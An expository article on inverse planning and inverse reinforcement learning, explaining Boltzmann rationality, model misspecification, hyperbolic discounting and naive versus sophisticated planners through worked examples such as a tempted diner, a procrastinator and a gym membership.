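# When inverse planning assumes the wrong kind of agent: false assumptions about rationality and belief in goal inference and prediction

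## How inverse planning predicts an agent, and the assumptions it makes

Inverse planning is a method of inferring an agent's goals, and sometimes its beliefs, from its actions. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and finds actions to achieve it. An observer watches an agent act, works out which goal would make those actions sensible, and then plans for that goal to predict what the agent will do next. Both the agent and the observer can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program.

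In cognitive science, inverse planning is a theory of how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, modelled an observer who assumes that others tend to act rationally towards their goals, within the limits of their surroundings. In a simple animated world, this observer could infer a character's goal and predict what it would do in a new situation or when the obstacles changed. Their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), proposed a fuller framework that covers beliefs and desires as well as goals.

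Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method closely related to inverse planning, infers an agent's reward function, which formally represents its goal by giving the value to the agent of each state or action. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) separates the two by scope, since inverse planning also models the mental computations behind an action, which reward learning alone generally cannot recover. Both need an assumption about how an agent gets from goals to actions, and a false assumption causes much the same problems in either.

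Inferring goals is useful in robotics because a robot that knows what a person's movements were for can plan new ones when somebody rearranges the room, whereas copying the original movements would fail. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) gave a robot arm one to three demonstrations of tasks such as standing utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model (a neural network that handles both images and text) proposed short programs describing what the demonstrator might have intended. A planner then scored each program by how rational the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had that intention. In new scenes, the robot planned how to achieve the goal described by the best-scoring program. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of systems that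 planned with a vision-language model but had no such test of rationality.

### The calculation

An observer who wants a forecast works through five steps.

1. List the goals the agent might have and give each a starting probability, the prior.
2. For each goal, compute the Q-value of every action in every state. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action there and follows the assumed behaviour from then on.
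3. Turn the Q-values into probabilities of actions, using a behaviour model: a rule for how an agent with that goal would choose.
4. Watch the agent, and update the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule.
5. For the new situation, plan afresh under each goal and average the forecasts, weighting each goal by its current probability.

If the agent takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, Bayes' rule gives

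P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

A goal becomes more probable whenever the agent does something that is more likely under that goal than under the others. The posterior is the observer's probabilities over goals after seeing the agent act. The observer's conclusions all depend on the behaviour model and the list of possible goals, which together make up the goal model.

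People seem to do something like inverse planning. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had 222 participants play a treasure hunt in which some of the chests stood behind barriers. To pass a barrier, a participant needed an amulet of the right colour, which one of several wizards had. The participant did not know which wizard had it, but a second player did. At each step the participant could watch that player move, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one. In one map, the second player's right turn at the third step showed where the amulet was. Participants watched for 2.86 steps on average, and a model that inferred goals and beliefs by Bayes' rule watched for about 3. With two more wizards in the map, both participants and the model watched for 7 steps. Across all the maps, the model's watching times correlated with participants'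 at 0.83, about as strongly as one half of the participants correlated with the other half.

That is good evidence that people treat others as near-rational planners, but not that others are near-rational planners. The second player in the treasure hunt was a computer character with full knowledge of the map, so the experimenters had made the assumptions behind the inference true.

### The Boltzmann formula

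The usual behaviour model is Boltzmann rationality, also known as noisy rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the agent's actions track Q-values. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action. For values in between, how much more likely one action is than another depends on β and the difference between their Q-values. An action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and 148 times as likely when β = 5. The agent therefore makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the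 rewards.

Why an exponential? Researchers have offered several justifications, and they come from quite different places.

The oldest argument for the Boltzmann formula starts from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, that the relative probability of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from a version of this axiom. Suppose the ratio of two actions' probabilities is a function ψ(d) of the difference d between their Q-values. Take three actions, where d₁ is the difference between the first and second, and d₂ is the difference between the second and third. Multiplying the probability ratios for these two pairs gives the ratio of the first to the third, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better actions are always likelier, the only functions that satisfy this are exponentials, exp(βd).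 Luce meant his axiom to describe how people choose, while Pitis uses it as a rule for how a designed agent *should* choose.

The formula has a well-known flaw as a description, which *LESS is More* (2020) addresses for robots that predict human movement. If a walker has two equally good ways round a table, the formula gives each a probability of one half. But if we count the left-hand route as two paths a centimetre apart, the formula gives the left side a probability of two thirds, although nothing about the walker has changed.

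Another justification for the Boltzmann formula, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), assumes that a person perceives each option's value with a random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice, but it does not if they follow a different distribution.

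*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead justifies the Boltzmann distribution by the observer's ignorance. Suppose the observer knows only that a person settles for good enough, making choices that fall short of the best possible reward by some amount ε on average. The distribution that adds no further assumptions is the one with the highest entropy, which is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower β for a larger ε. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take another argument, based on effort, from earlier work on bounded agents. If an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good, the Boltzmann policy is the best it can do, and β measures how much energy it has.

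Cundy and Filan also mention the formula's success in explaining how people place bets and look at adverts. But none of the derivations establishes that human errors follow the formula. This limitation is clearest in the argument from entropy, which holds only for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's mistakes except the average loss they cause, and psychologists know much more than that. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is far more complex than any of the behaviour models in common use, including Boltzmann rationality.

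### Three assumptions, and an everyday failure of each

In its standard form the method assumes near-optimal choice with independent noise, full knowledge of the world, and preferences that stay consistent over time.

Near-optimal choice means that the agent mostly does what is best for its goal, and that a mistake today has no bearing on whether it makes the same mistake tomorrow. Cundy and Filan describe a person who always crosses the city by taxi because they are used to considering only taxis and walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be quicker, but it never occurs to them. If the formula gives the taxi a probability of 10% for somebody who only wants to arrive quickly, it gives ten taxis in a row a probability of one in ten billion. A goal that makes taxis attractive then explains the trips far better, so the observer concludes that the person enjoys sitting in taxis. *Beyond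 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other errors that consistently go in one direction, including loss aversion, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities.

The full-knowledge assumption is that the agent knows the true state of the world and the true effects of its actions. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, give the example of somebody who walks to a café that has already closed. If an observer knows the café is closed and assumes the walker knows it too, the observer computes Q-values from the true state, in which the walker cannot get coffee. Wanting coffee then cannot explain the trip, so the observer infers something else, such as a liking for walks. The observer's forecast is also wrong, because the walker will stay at home in the evening after learning the opening hours, while the observer still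 expects them to set out. Ying and colleagues avoid this by computing Q-values from what the agent *believes* the state to be, which requires them to infer the beliefs along with the goal.

An agent is time-consistent if its ranking of future options does not change merely because time passes. An agent that cares equally about all future moments is time-consistent. So is one that discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by the same fraction for every step of delay, because an extra delay then shrinks the value of all the options in the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter is not time-consistent, because it weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1+kd), where a larger k means greater impatience. This weight drops steeply over the first few steps of delay and then flattens, so a reward gains a lot of weight in the last few steps before it arrives, and the agent's ranking can reverse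 as the reward comes near.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit on any day, relaxing has no effect on it, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. An agent with consistent preferences over time would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice puts it off until the last possible day. After she had waited six days, an observer who assumed optimal choice plus random noise was very confident that finishing the paper was not worth the effort to her. When she finished it, the observer's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the observer could explain her choices only as mostly noise. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care about finishing.

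### Why more data does not help

Watching an agent for longer reduces errors that come from having too little data, but not necessarily errors that come from false assumptions about the agent. The posterior is broad after three observations and narrow after three thousand, and it narrows around the true goal and the true behaviour if both are among the possibilities the observer considers.

Alice's observer has a different problem, which is that the model is misspecified. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. He gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, and a line fitted to one stretch predicts the rest poorly. This differs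 from overfitting, in which a model mistakes chance patterns in a small sample for real ones, because here there are plenty of points.

The statistician Robert Berk worked out what a Bayesian observer does in this position. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values even though none of them is true. In modern terms, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, these are the values closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

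D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

Here P(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and Q(y) is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it is large when the model assigns a tiny probability to outcomes that happen often.

Probability also concentrates quickly on the least wrong hypothesis. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a paper on economic agents with mistaken models, includes the calculation for two hypotheses. If their divergences from the truth are K₁ and K₂, with K₁ the smaller, n observations multiply the odds in favour of the first by roughly exp(n(K₂ − K₁)). Only the difference between K₁ and K₂ matters, so a badly wrong hypothesis can still end up with nearly all the probability if the others on the list are worse.

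So the posterior's narrowness no longer indicates its accuracy. Jewson notes that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not fix misspecification. One common response is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes each observation count for less. This guards against overconfidence, but the observer still moves toward the same wrong answer, though more slowly.

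### Good predictions from a wrong goal

An observer can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of somebody who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands the real goal could score 100%, but only with an accurate picture of how the task leads to the goal, and a few small errors in that picture would pull the score below 99%. Choosing the more accurate predictor would then mean choosing the wrong goal. The mistake would show when a short cut became available, because the person would take it while the first observer would expect them to carry on with the boring task.

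Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument. A person's goal affects the details of what they do, so an observer who has inferred the right goal ought to predict those details better. Someone studying for an exam, for example, reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where models that ignored the tree structure linguists attribute to sentences predicted the next word better. This analogy from another field shows only that the objection might fail. How much the objection matters in a given case depends on whether the data include situations in which the rival goals would lead to different actions, which an observer can often check.

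Steinhardt similarly proposes counting a parameter value as good only if it predicts well across a wide range of situations, including ones that never arose. That is the right standard for forecasting, but it may still be too weak for learning what somebody values. His essay with Evans argues this through the case of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it predicts his behavior well in a great many imaginable situations.

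### A worked example: the snack and the meal

For example, an agent can have a snack, worth 6 to it and 1 step away, or a meal, worth 10 and 4 steps away. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so it weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1+d), and it always takes the option with the higher discounted value. The snack's discounted value is 6/2 = 3 and the meal's is 10/5 = 2, so the agent takes the snack.

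The observer assumes that the agent does not discount and follows a Boltzmann choice rule with β fixed at 1. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the true values (snack 6, meal 10) and the reverse (snack 10, meal 6). Under these assumptions, the agent would choose the snack with probability 1/(1+e⁴), or 1.8%, if the true values held, and 98.2% if the reversed values held. Each snack choice the observer sees therefore multiplies the odds on the reversed values by e⁴, or about 55.

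| Snacks observed | Odds on the reversed values | Forecast that the next choice is the snack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 2,981 to 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 162,755 to 1 | 98% |

The theory of misspecified posteriors predicts this growth. In this situation the agent always takes the snack, so the KL divergence from the truth is 0.018 for the reversed values and 4.018 for the true ones. The difference is 4, so after n choices the odds favoring the reversed values have grown by a factor of exp(4n). Raising the likelihood to the power of one quarter would cut the factor per choice from 55 to 2.7, and it would then take twelve snacks to shift the odds as much as three did before.

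By the usual measures the observer is doing well, since it gives 98% probability to the option the agent keeps choosing. But if both options are 9 steps further away and the agent must commit to one of them, it compares 6/11 = 0.55 with 10/14 = 0.71 and chooses the meal, which the observer had put at 2%. Three extra steps are enough to reverse the choice, because the values are then 1.2 and 1.25. The observer's model does not include delay, so its forecast is the same at any distance. If the agent could change its mind on the way, its behaviour would also depend on whether it foresees its own reversal, as sophisticated planners do and naive ones do not.

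The observer learns little from the surprise. One choice of the distant meal lowers the odds in favor of the reversed values from 162,755:1 to 2,981:1, and the observer still forecasts the snack for the next choice with 98% probability. The odds are even after three such choices. After a fourth, the observer considers the true values 55 times as likely as the reverse and forecasts the meal with 96% probability. If the snack is then 1 step away again, that forecast is also wrong, although the observer now has the goal right.

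If near and distant choices come up at random and equally often, neither hypothesis is closer to the truth. The log odds then wander up and down in steps of 4, and the observer swings between near-certainty of one answer and near-certainty of the other. Berk had found that the posterior need not converge when several wrong answers are equally close to the truth. Estimating β from the choices instead of fixing it at 1 would still not give a good forecast, because the best fit to an even mixture is β = 0, which treats each choice as a coin toss even though the agent is perfectly predictable.

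## A diner who gives in to temptation: agents whose preferences change with time

An agent that can change its mind on the way has to predict its own later choices, and may predict them badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied this problem using the example of a person looking for lunch in a small town laid out as a grid. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Branch D1 is slightly nearer the start than branch D2, but D2 is beside the shortest route to the café. A longer route to the café passes the noodle shop instead of D2.

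A naive planner assumes that its preferences won't change. It sets off for the café by the shortest route, comes close to D2, and stops there for a donut. This path is inefficient whatever the diner likes best, because someone who wanted a donut would have gone to D1 and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that it would stop at D2, so it takes the longer route.

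The donut and the café correspond to the snack and the meal in the earlier example. Suppose a donut is worth 6 and a café lunch 10, with k = 1 and no noise. Three separate roads leave the start. One leads to D1, one passes D2 on the way to the café, and one takes a longer route to the café.

| Outcome | Steps away | Discounted value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 9 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Donut at D2, on the short road | 10 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
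| Café by the short road | 13 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Café by the long road | 15 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

The naive diner takes the short road, planning to reach the café, an outcome it values at 0.71. One step from D2 its ranking reverses, as it did with the snack and the meal, so it goes in and gets the outcome it had ranked last. The sophisticated diner foresees this reversal and takes the long road to the café. If that road were one step longer, its value would fall to 0.59 and the diner would choose a donut at D1 instead. A diner who valued the café lunch at more than 15 would walk past D2, and a sophisticated one would know this and take the short road.

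### The term in which the two planners differ

Evans and colleagues describe both planners with one pair of equations. Let d be the delay between the moment of planning and the moment the planner is imagining. In the notation used so far,

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

Here U(s, a) is the immediate utility of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the planner expects to take there. The expected utility EU corresponds to the Q-value. The definition is recursive because, to value an action now, the planner has to predict its next choice, which depends on the choice after that, and so on to the end of the walk.

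The planners differ only in how they imagine a′:

- naive: a′ is drawn from P(· | s′, d + 1)
- sophisticated: a′ is drawn from P(· | s′, 0)

The diner makes every actual choice with d = 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts its later choices using the rule it will follow when it makes them. At the start of the walk, the naive diner imagines comparing 6/11 with 10/14 outside D2, and expects to walk on. When it gets there, it compares 6/2 with 10/5 and goes in. If k = 0, delay makes no difference, and both planners become the ordinary Boltzmann agent.

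### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

Because an observer sees only the diner's path, Evans and colleagues' model treats five things as unknown: the utilities of the restaurants, the diner's beliefs about which are open, the discount strength k, the rationality coefficient β, and whether the diner is time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. It gives each a uniform prior over a bounded range, then weights every combination on a grid of values by how probable that combination makes the observed actions. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting at a short delay.

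Here too, the observer can infer only combinations of properties. If the diner knows which shops are open, the path that ends at D2 means either β is very low or the diner is naive. A naive diner must value the café more than the donut, or it would not have set out for the café, but not so much more that it could resist the donut. With the numbers in the table, the café lunch must be worth between 8.4 and 15. If k is 2 instead of 1, the upper limit rises to 18, so an observer who does not know k cannot determine the utilities exactly either. The long route requires a similar balance, because a diner who valued the café much more, or discounted less, could have walked past D2 without giving in.

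Next, Evans and colleagues showed the model three lunches by the same diner on different maps. The diner ate donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, that the diner prefers the café. The donut lunches are only weak evidence against that preference, because a discounter who prefers the café will still eat donuts when a shop is close and hard to avoid. The long walk is harder to explain if the diner prefers donuts. Given the same lunches, a model that assumes time-consistent preferences infers that the diner prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Assuming that much noise makes its predictions about the next lunch less certain.

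Still, a probability of 0.59 is odds of only 1.4 to 1, and it rises as the prior probability of high noise falls. Evans and colleagues did not test the two models on further lunches, so the case shows how a better behaviour model can reverse an inference, but not how much it improves forecast accuracy.

### What human judges thought

The diner is fictional, so he has no true preference to check the model against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

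In their first experiment, 120 participants each saw one of the two paths. The experimenters told them that the diner had accurate knowledge of the shops, and showed them two of the diner's earlier lunches, which suggested a preference for the café. Participants then scored four supplied explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for the path that ended at D2, and avoiding temptation scored highest for the long route. The other explanations included wanting variety and liking long walks.

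In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier lunches, did not know whether the diner's beliefs were accurate, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one saw a path ending at D2, and 40 saw the long route, now with the noodle shop closed. Both the participants and the model now ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences, for example that the diner had not known D1 was open or simply liked D2 better. The model ranks temptation lower because it fits the path only for a narrow range of utilities, while the other explanations fit for a wide range.

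In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the diner preferred the café. The paper reports a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers, and a 95% margin would be nearer 14. Either margin includes an even split. The similarity between 54% and the model's 0.59 is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because 54% is the share of people who gave that answer, while 0.59 is how confident one observer should be in it. The result does count against the idea that people simply tally choices, since a tally favours donuts by two to one.

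Agreement with human judges can show that the model explains behaviour as people do, but not that people are right. If people infer temptation too readily from a long walk, a model that matches them makes the same mistake. A test of accuracy would need real diners whose preferences the experimenter had measured independently. Evans and colleagues name alternatives to the human standard as a priority for later work.

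### Temptation or a mistake about the noodle shop?

The long route can also be explained without temptation. Perhaps the diner likes noodles, believed the noodle shop was open, found it closed, and carried on to the café. If the diner was fairly sure the shop was open, the path fits best when noodles have a high utility, but if the diner did not think it was open, the utility of noodles makes no difference to the fit. A single walk is therefore consistent with at least two explanations, which lead to different predictions about the diner's next lunch.

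Small changes to the town would distinguish them. The table assumes that noise is low and that any diner avoiding temptation prefers the café to noodles.

| Change | Diner avoiding temptation | Diner who thought the noodle shop was open | Diner who enjoys the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner learns that the noodle shop is closed | Still takes the long route | Takes the short route | Still takes the long route |
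| D2 closes down | Takes the short route | Still takes the long route | Still takes the long route |
| The noodle shop opens | Walks past it | Eats there | Walks past it |

Knowing what the diner could see, and when, also helps an observer infer preferences. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a diner who could not tell whether a Japanese restaurant was open without entering a particular room. The diner went there, turned back and ate at a Chinese restaurant. This path suggests a strong liking for Japanese food if the Japanese restaurant was closed, but weak or inconsistent preferences if it was open. The paper's system used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses, then updated the probabilities of the hypotheses step by step. It gave the ranking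 Japanese, Chinese, Mexican a probability of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. When asked directly for the probabilities, GPT-4o gave that ranking 1.2% in the closed case.

To tell naive from sophisticated planners, an observer can add an option that nobody ends up using. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can make only naive people finish later, because they put the task off expecting to use it. The extra opportunity can also lead people to finish earlier, but only if they are sophisticated and foresee that it would tempt them to delay.

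### How much behaviour can reveal

The procrastinator with nine days to write a paper looks like a clear case of hyperbolic discounting if the work takes the same effort on any day, and Steinhardt and Evans fixed that effort at 1 unit. If the effort varies, a time-consistent person may also wait, hoping for an easier day.

*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows how hard it can be to infer present bias from when an agent finishes a task. The agent is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, which means it discounts exponentially and also multiplies everything in the future by a present-bias factor, equal to 1 if it has no bias. Each day's net benefit from doing the task is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which the observer does not know. The observer does know the exact probability that the agent finishes on each day, as if from unlimited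 data. Even so, if that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, the observer cannot infer the present-bias factor, because for every possible value some distribution of benefits produces the same behaviour. This holds whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive about its bias.

Assuming a particular distribution gives an answer, but it may be false. In one example, the agent has no present bias and the true distribution is uniform. Observers who assumed a normal, log-normal, extreme value or logistic distribution estimated present-bias factors between 0.56 and 0.82, and some of these wrong models fitted almost perfectly. It helps to ask the agent each day what it would pay to continue, because the value of waiting for an easier day falls quickly near the deadline, and present bias slows that fall. In the same example, five days of answers revealed almost nothing about the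 present-bias factor, but twenty days were enough to identify it if the observer already knew that the agent did not otherwise discount the future.

Economists who assume more about the agent reach more hopeful conclusions. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that a sophisticated agent's discounting and utilities can be recovered from how its choice probabilities change over a finite period. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models of this family, which usually derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming Gumbel-distributed errors. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) finds that sophisticated agents' discount factors are usually recoverable in principle but hard to estimate precisely. Its method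 relies on restrictions that poorly capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias.

Even an observer who knows the discount function exactly faces a different limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate time inconsistency with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent is inside the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive planner therefore buys the membership but never exercises, while a sophisticated planner doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, which keeps its initial preferences and so buys the membership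 and exercises.

Now compare the naive planner with somebody who has quite different values.

| Person | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |

At the start, buying is worth 1 more than going home for both people, and at the gym, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives them identical choice probabilities at any β. An observer could watch them in this setting indefinitely without learning which of them would be better off exercising.

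Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. For each reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's discounting but not under a different discount function, provided that the two discount functions shrink rewards by different fractions over the first step. The result applies to resolute, naive and sophisticated planners. An observer may thus be able to predict what the agent will do on the same map but not what it would do there if it stopped discounting hyperbolically.

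New choices do help distinguish particular pairs of explanations. A contract that bound the buyer to exercise would be worth 1 to the person who wants to be fit, the same as they expect from an ordinary membership. It would be worth only 0.5 to the person who likes having a membership, so they would prefer the ordinary kind. But the theorem also applies to the enlarged set of choices, so other rival explanations would remain. Evans and colleagues' model gets a definite answer partly because it assigns unknown utilities only to restaurants, which leaves out a diner who enjoys the long road for its own sake, and partly because it uses priors to choose between explanations that the paths don't distinguish.

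### Other reasons for changing course

An agent's choices can change with time for reasons other than discounting. *More than Irrational*, a paper on modelling the users of AI systems, describes agents that plan as well as their limits allow but whose bounded memory makes their beliefs inconsistent over time. An agent may also be learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches somebody improve with practice. They prove that some ways of inferring the learner's reward function have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A diner who tries donuts twice before settling on the café could be any of these agents.

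Language models' time preferences can depend on how a question is posed. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured values of k below 0.005 in language models, against about 0.013 in people, which makes the models several times more patient. Step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. They also offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the earlier payment could meet. It picked the later payment about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose consistently with the deadline at least 95% of the time. For the less consistent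 models, a discount rate estimated from one set of questions is a poor predictor of answers to another.

### Which preference is the real one?

We can predict the diner's lunch without answering this question, because the utilities, discounting and planner type together determine the path. But the answer matters if we want to help the diner. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent (2026)* studies how a principal can remove distracting tasks or add shortcuts so that a present-biased agent reaches its goal. Closing D2 would help the diner in this way if the café is what counts, but it would be interference if the donut counts just as much.

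Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the diner's preferences. The best evidence for this is that the sophisticated diner takes the long route, which adds two steps, to avoid the donut, while nothing in its behaviour suggests an equal effort to avoid the café. The preference for the café also lasts longer. On the ten steps to D2 in the worked example, the diner prefers the café at the first seven choice points and the donut only at the last three.

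But the detour shows what the diner wanted at the start, and the diner would not share that preference at the door of D2. The undiscounted ranking can also differ from the ranking at the start. If the café lunch were worth 8 instead of 10, the diner would prefer D1 at the start, by 0.60 to 0.57, and all the way to the shop. Undiscounted utility would still rank the café first, although the diner would prefer D1 at every moment of choice. Using that ranking looks more like imposing a rule against impatience than finding out what the diner wants.

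Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, treat a person with inconsistent preferences as a group of people who disagree. They point out that long-run utility, a standard measure in economics that removes the extra weight a person puts on the present, can violate the Pareto principle. Under that principle, an option is better if some of the selves prefer it and none objects. The principle alone does not rank the diner's options, since the early self wants the café and the late self wants the donut. Peitler and Schlag propose scaling each self's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, and adding the scores.

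We can apply their rule to the diner, with going hungry as the worst option. If we count only the self at the start and the self outside D2, the donut at D2 wins by 1.76 to 1.67. If we count a self for each of the ten points of choice, the café wins by 9.45 to 8.89. So giving the tempted self an equal say does not settle the matter either, because the answer depends on how many selves we divide a person into, and the diner's behaviour does not determine that number.

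The diner's change of preference may be partly a mistake rather than a change in taste. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found that people's valuations of delayed payments follow the hyperbolic pattern, but so do their answers in tasks with similar calculations and no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, which suggests that much of it comes from the difficulty of the calculations. This explanation is weaker for donuts than for money, because wanting a donut takes no arithmetic. It also doesn't clearly favour the diner's early preference over the late one, because the mistakes come from valuing distant payoffs, and all the payoffs are distant at the start.

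Information would settle the case of the closed noodle shop, but not this dispute. Evans, in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones, but the diner outside D2 may already know everything relevant about both lunches. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics (2025)* separates the process that produces a decision from the standard for judging it. An observer may choose long-run utility as the standard and count the moments of temptation as mistakes, but that choice does not follow from any model of the decision process. The 0.59 is a probability about one quantity in a model, the undiscounted utility of lunch. An observer who concludes that the diner would be better off at the café must also assume that this quantity is what matters, and no record of where the diner ate can establish that.

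## A short-sighted driver: modelling a biased agent as merely noisy

An experimenter can measure how much a false behaviour model distorts an inference only if the agent's true reward function is known. It isn't known for the fictional diner or for a real person, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents in *Human irrationality*. They gave each agent a reward function and a bias, had an observer infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour, and compared the result with the true one. One of their agents is a driver who plans less than a second ahead.

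### Biases as changes to one equation

A planner can find the value of every state by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

Here Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s after i rounds, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. The sum runs over the possible next states. All values start at zero, so Vᵢ(s) includes only the next i rewards. A rational agent repeats the update until the values stop changing, then takes the action with the highest value.

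Chan and colleagues made their biased agents by altering one part of the update at a time.

| Part of the update | Alteration | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | An average weighted towards better actions, with β setting how strongly | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Each probability raised to the power n, then rescaled | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Good outcomes made to look likelier, or less likely | Optimism or pessimism |
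| Reward | Gains and losses on a logarithmic scale, with losses multiplied by c | Prospect bias, which includes loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future reward | More weight on the largest single reward | Extremal bias, or judging an experience by its peak |
| Discounting | A lower γ, a fixed number of rounds, or hyperbolic discounting | Myopia or impatience |

An agent under the illusion of control underestimates the role of chance. If an action has two possible outcomes and succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 94% of the time. An agent with n = 0.1 plans as if it succeeded only 53% of the time.

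The simplest myopic agent stops after h rounds of the update. If h is 4, a reward five steps away has no effect on the agent's choices, however large it is.

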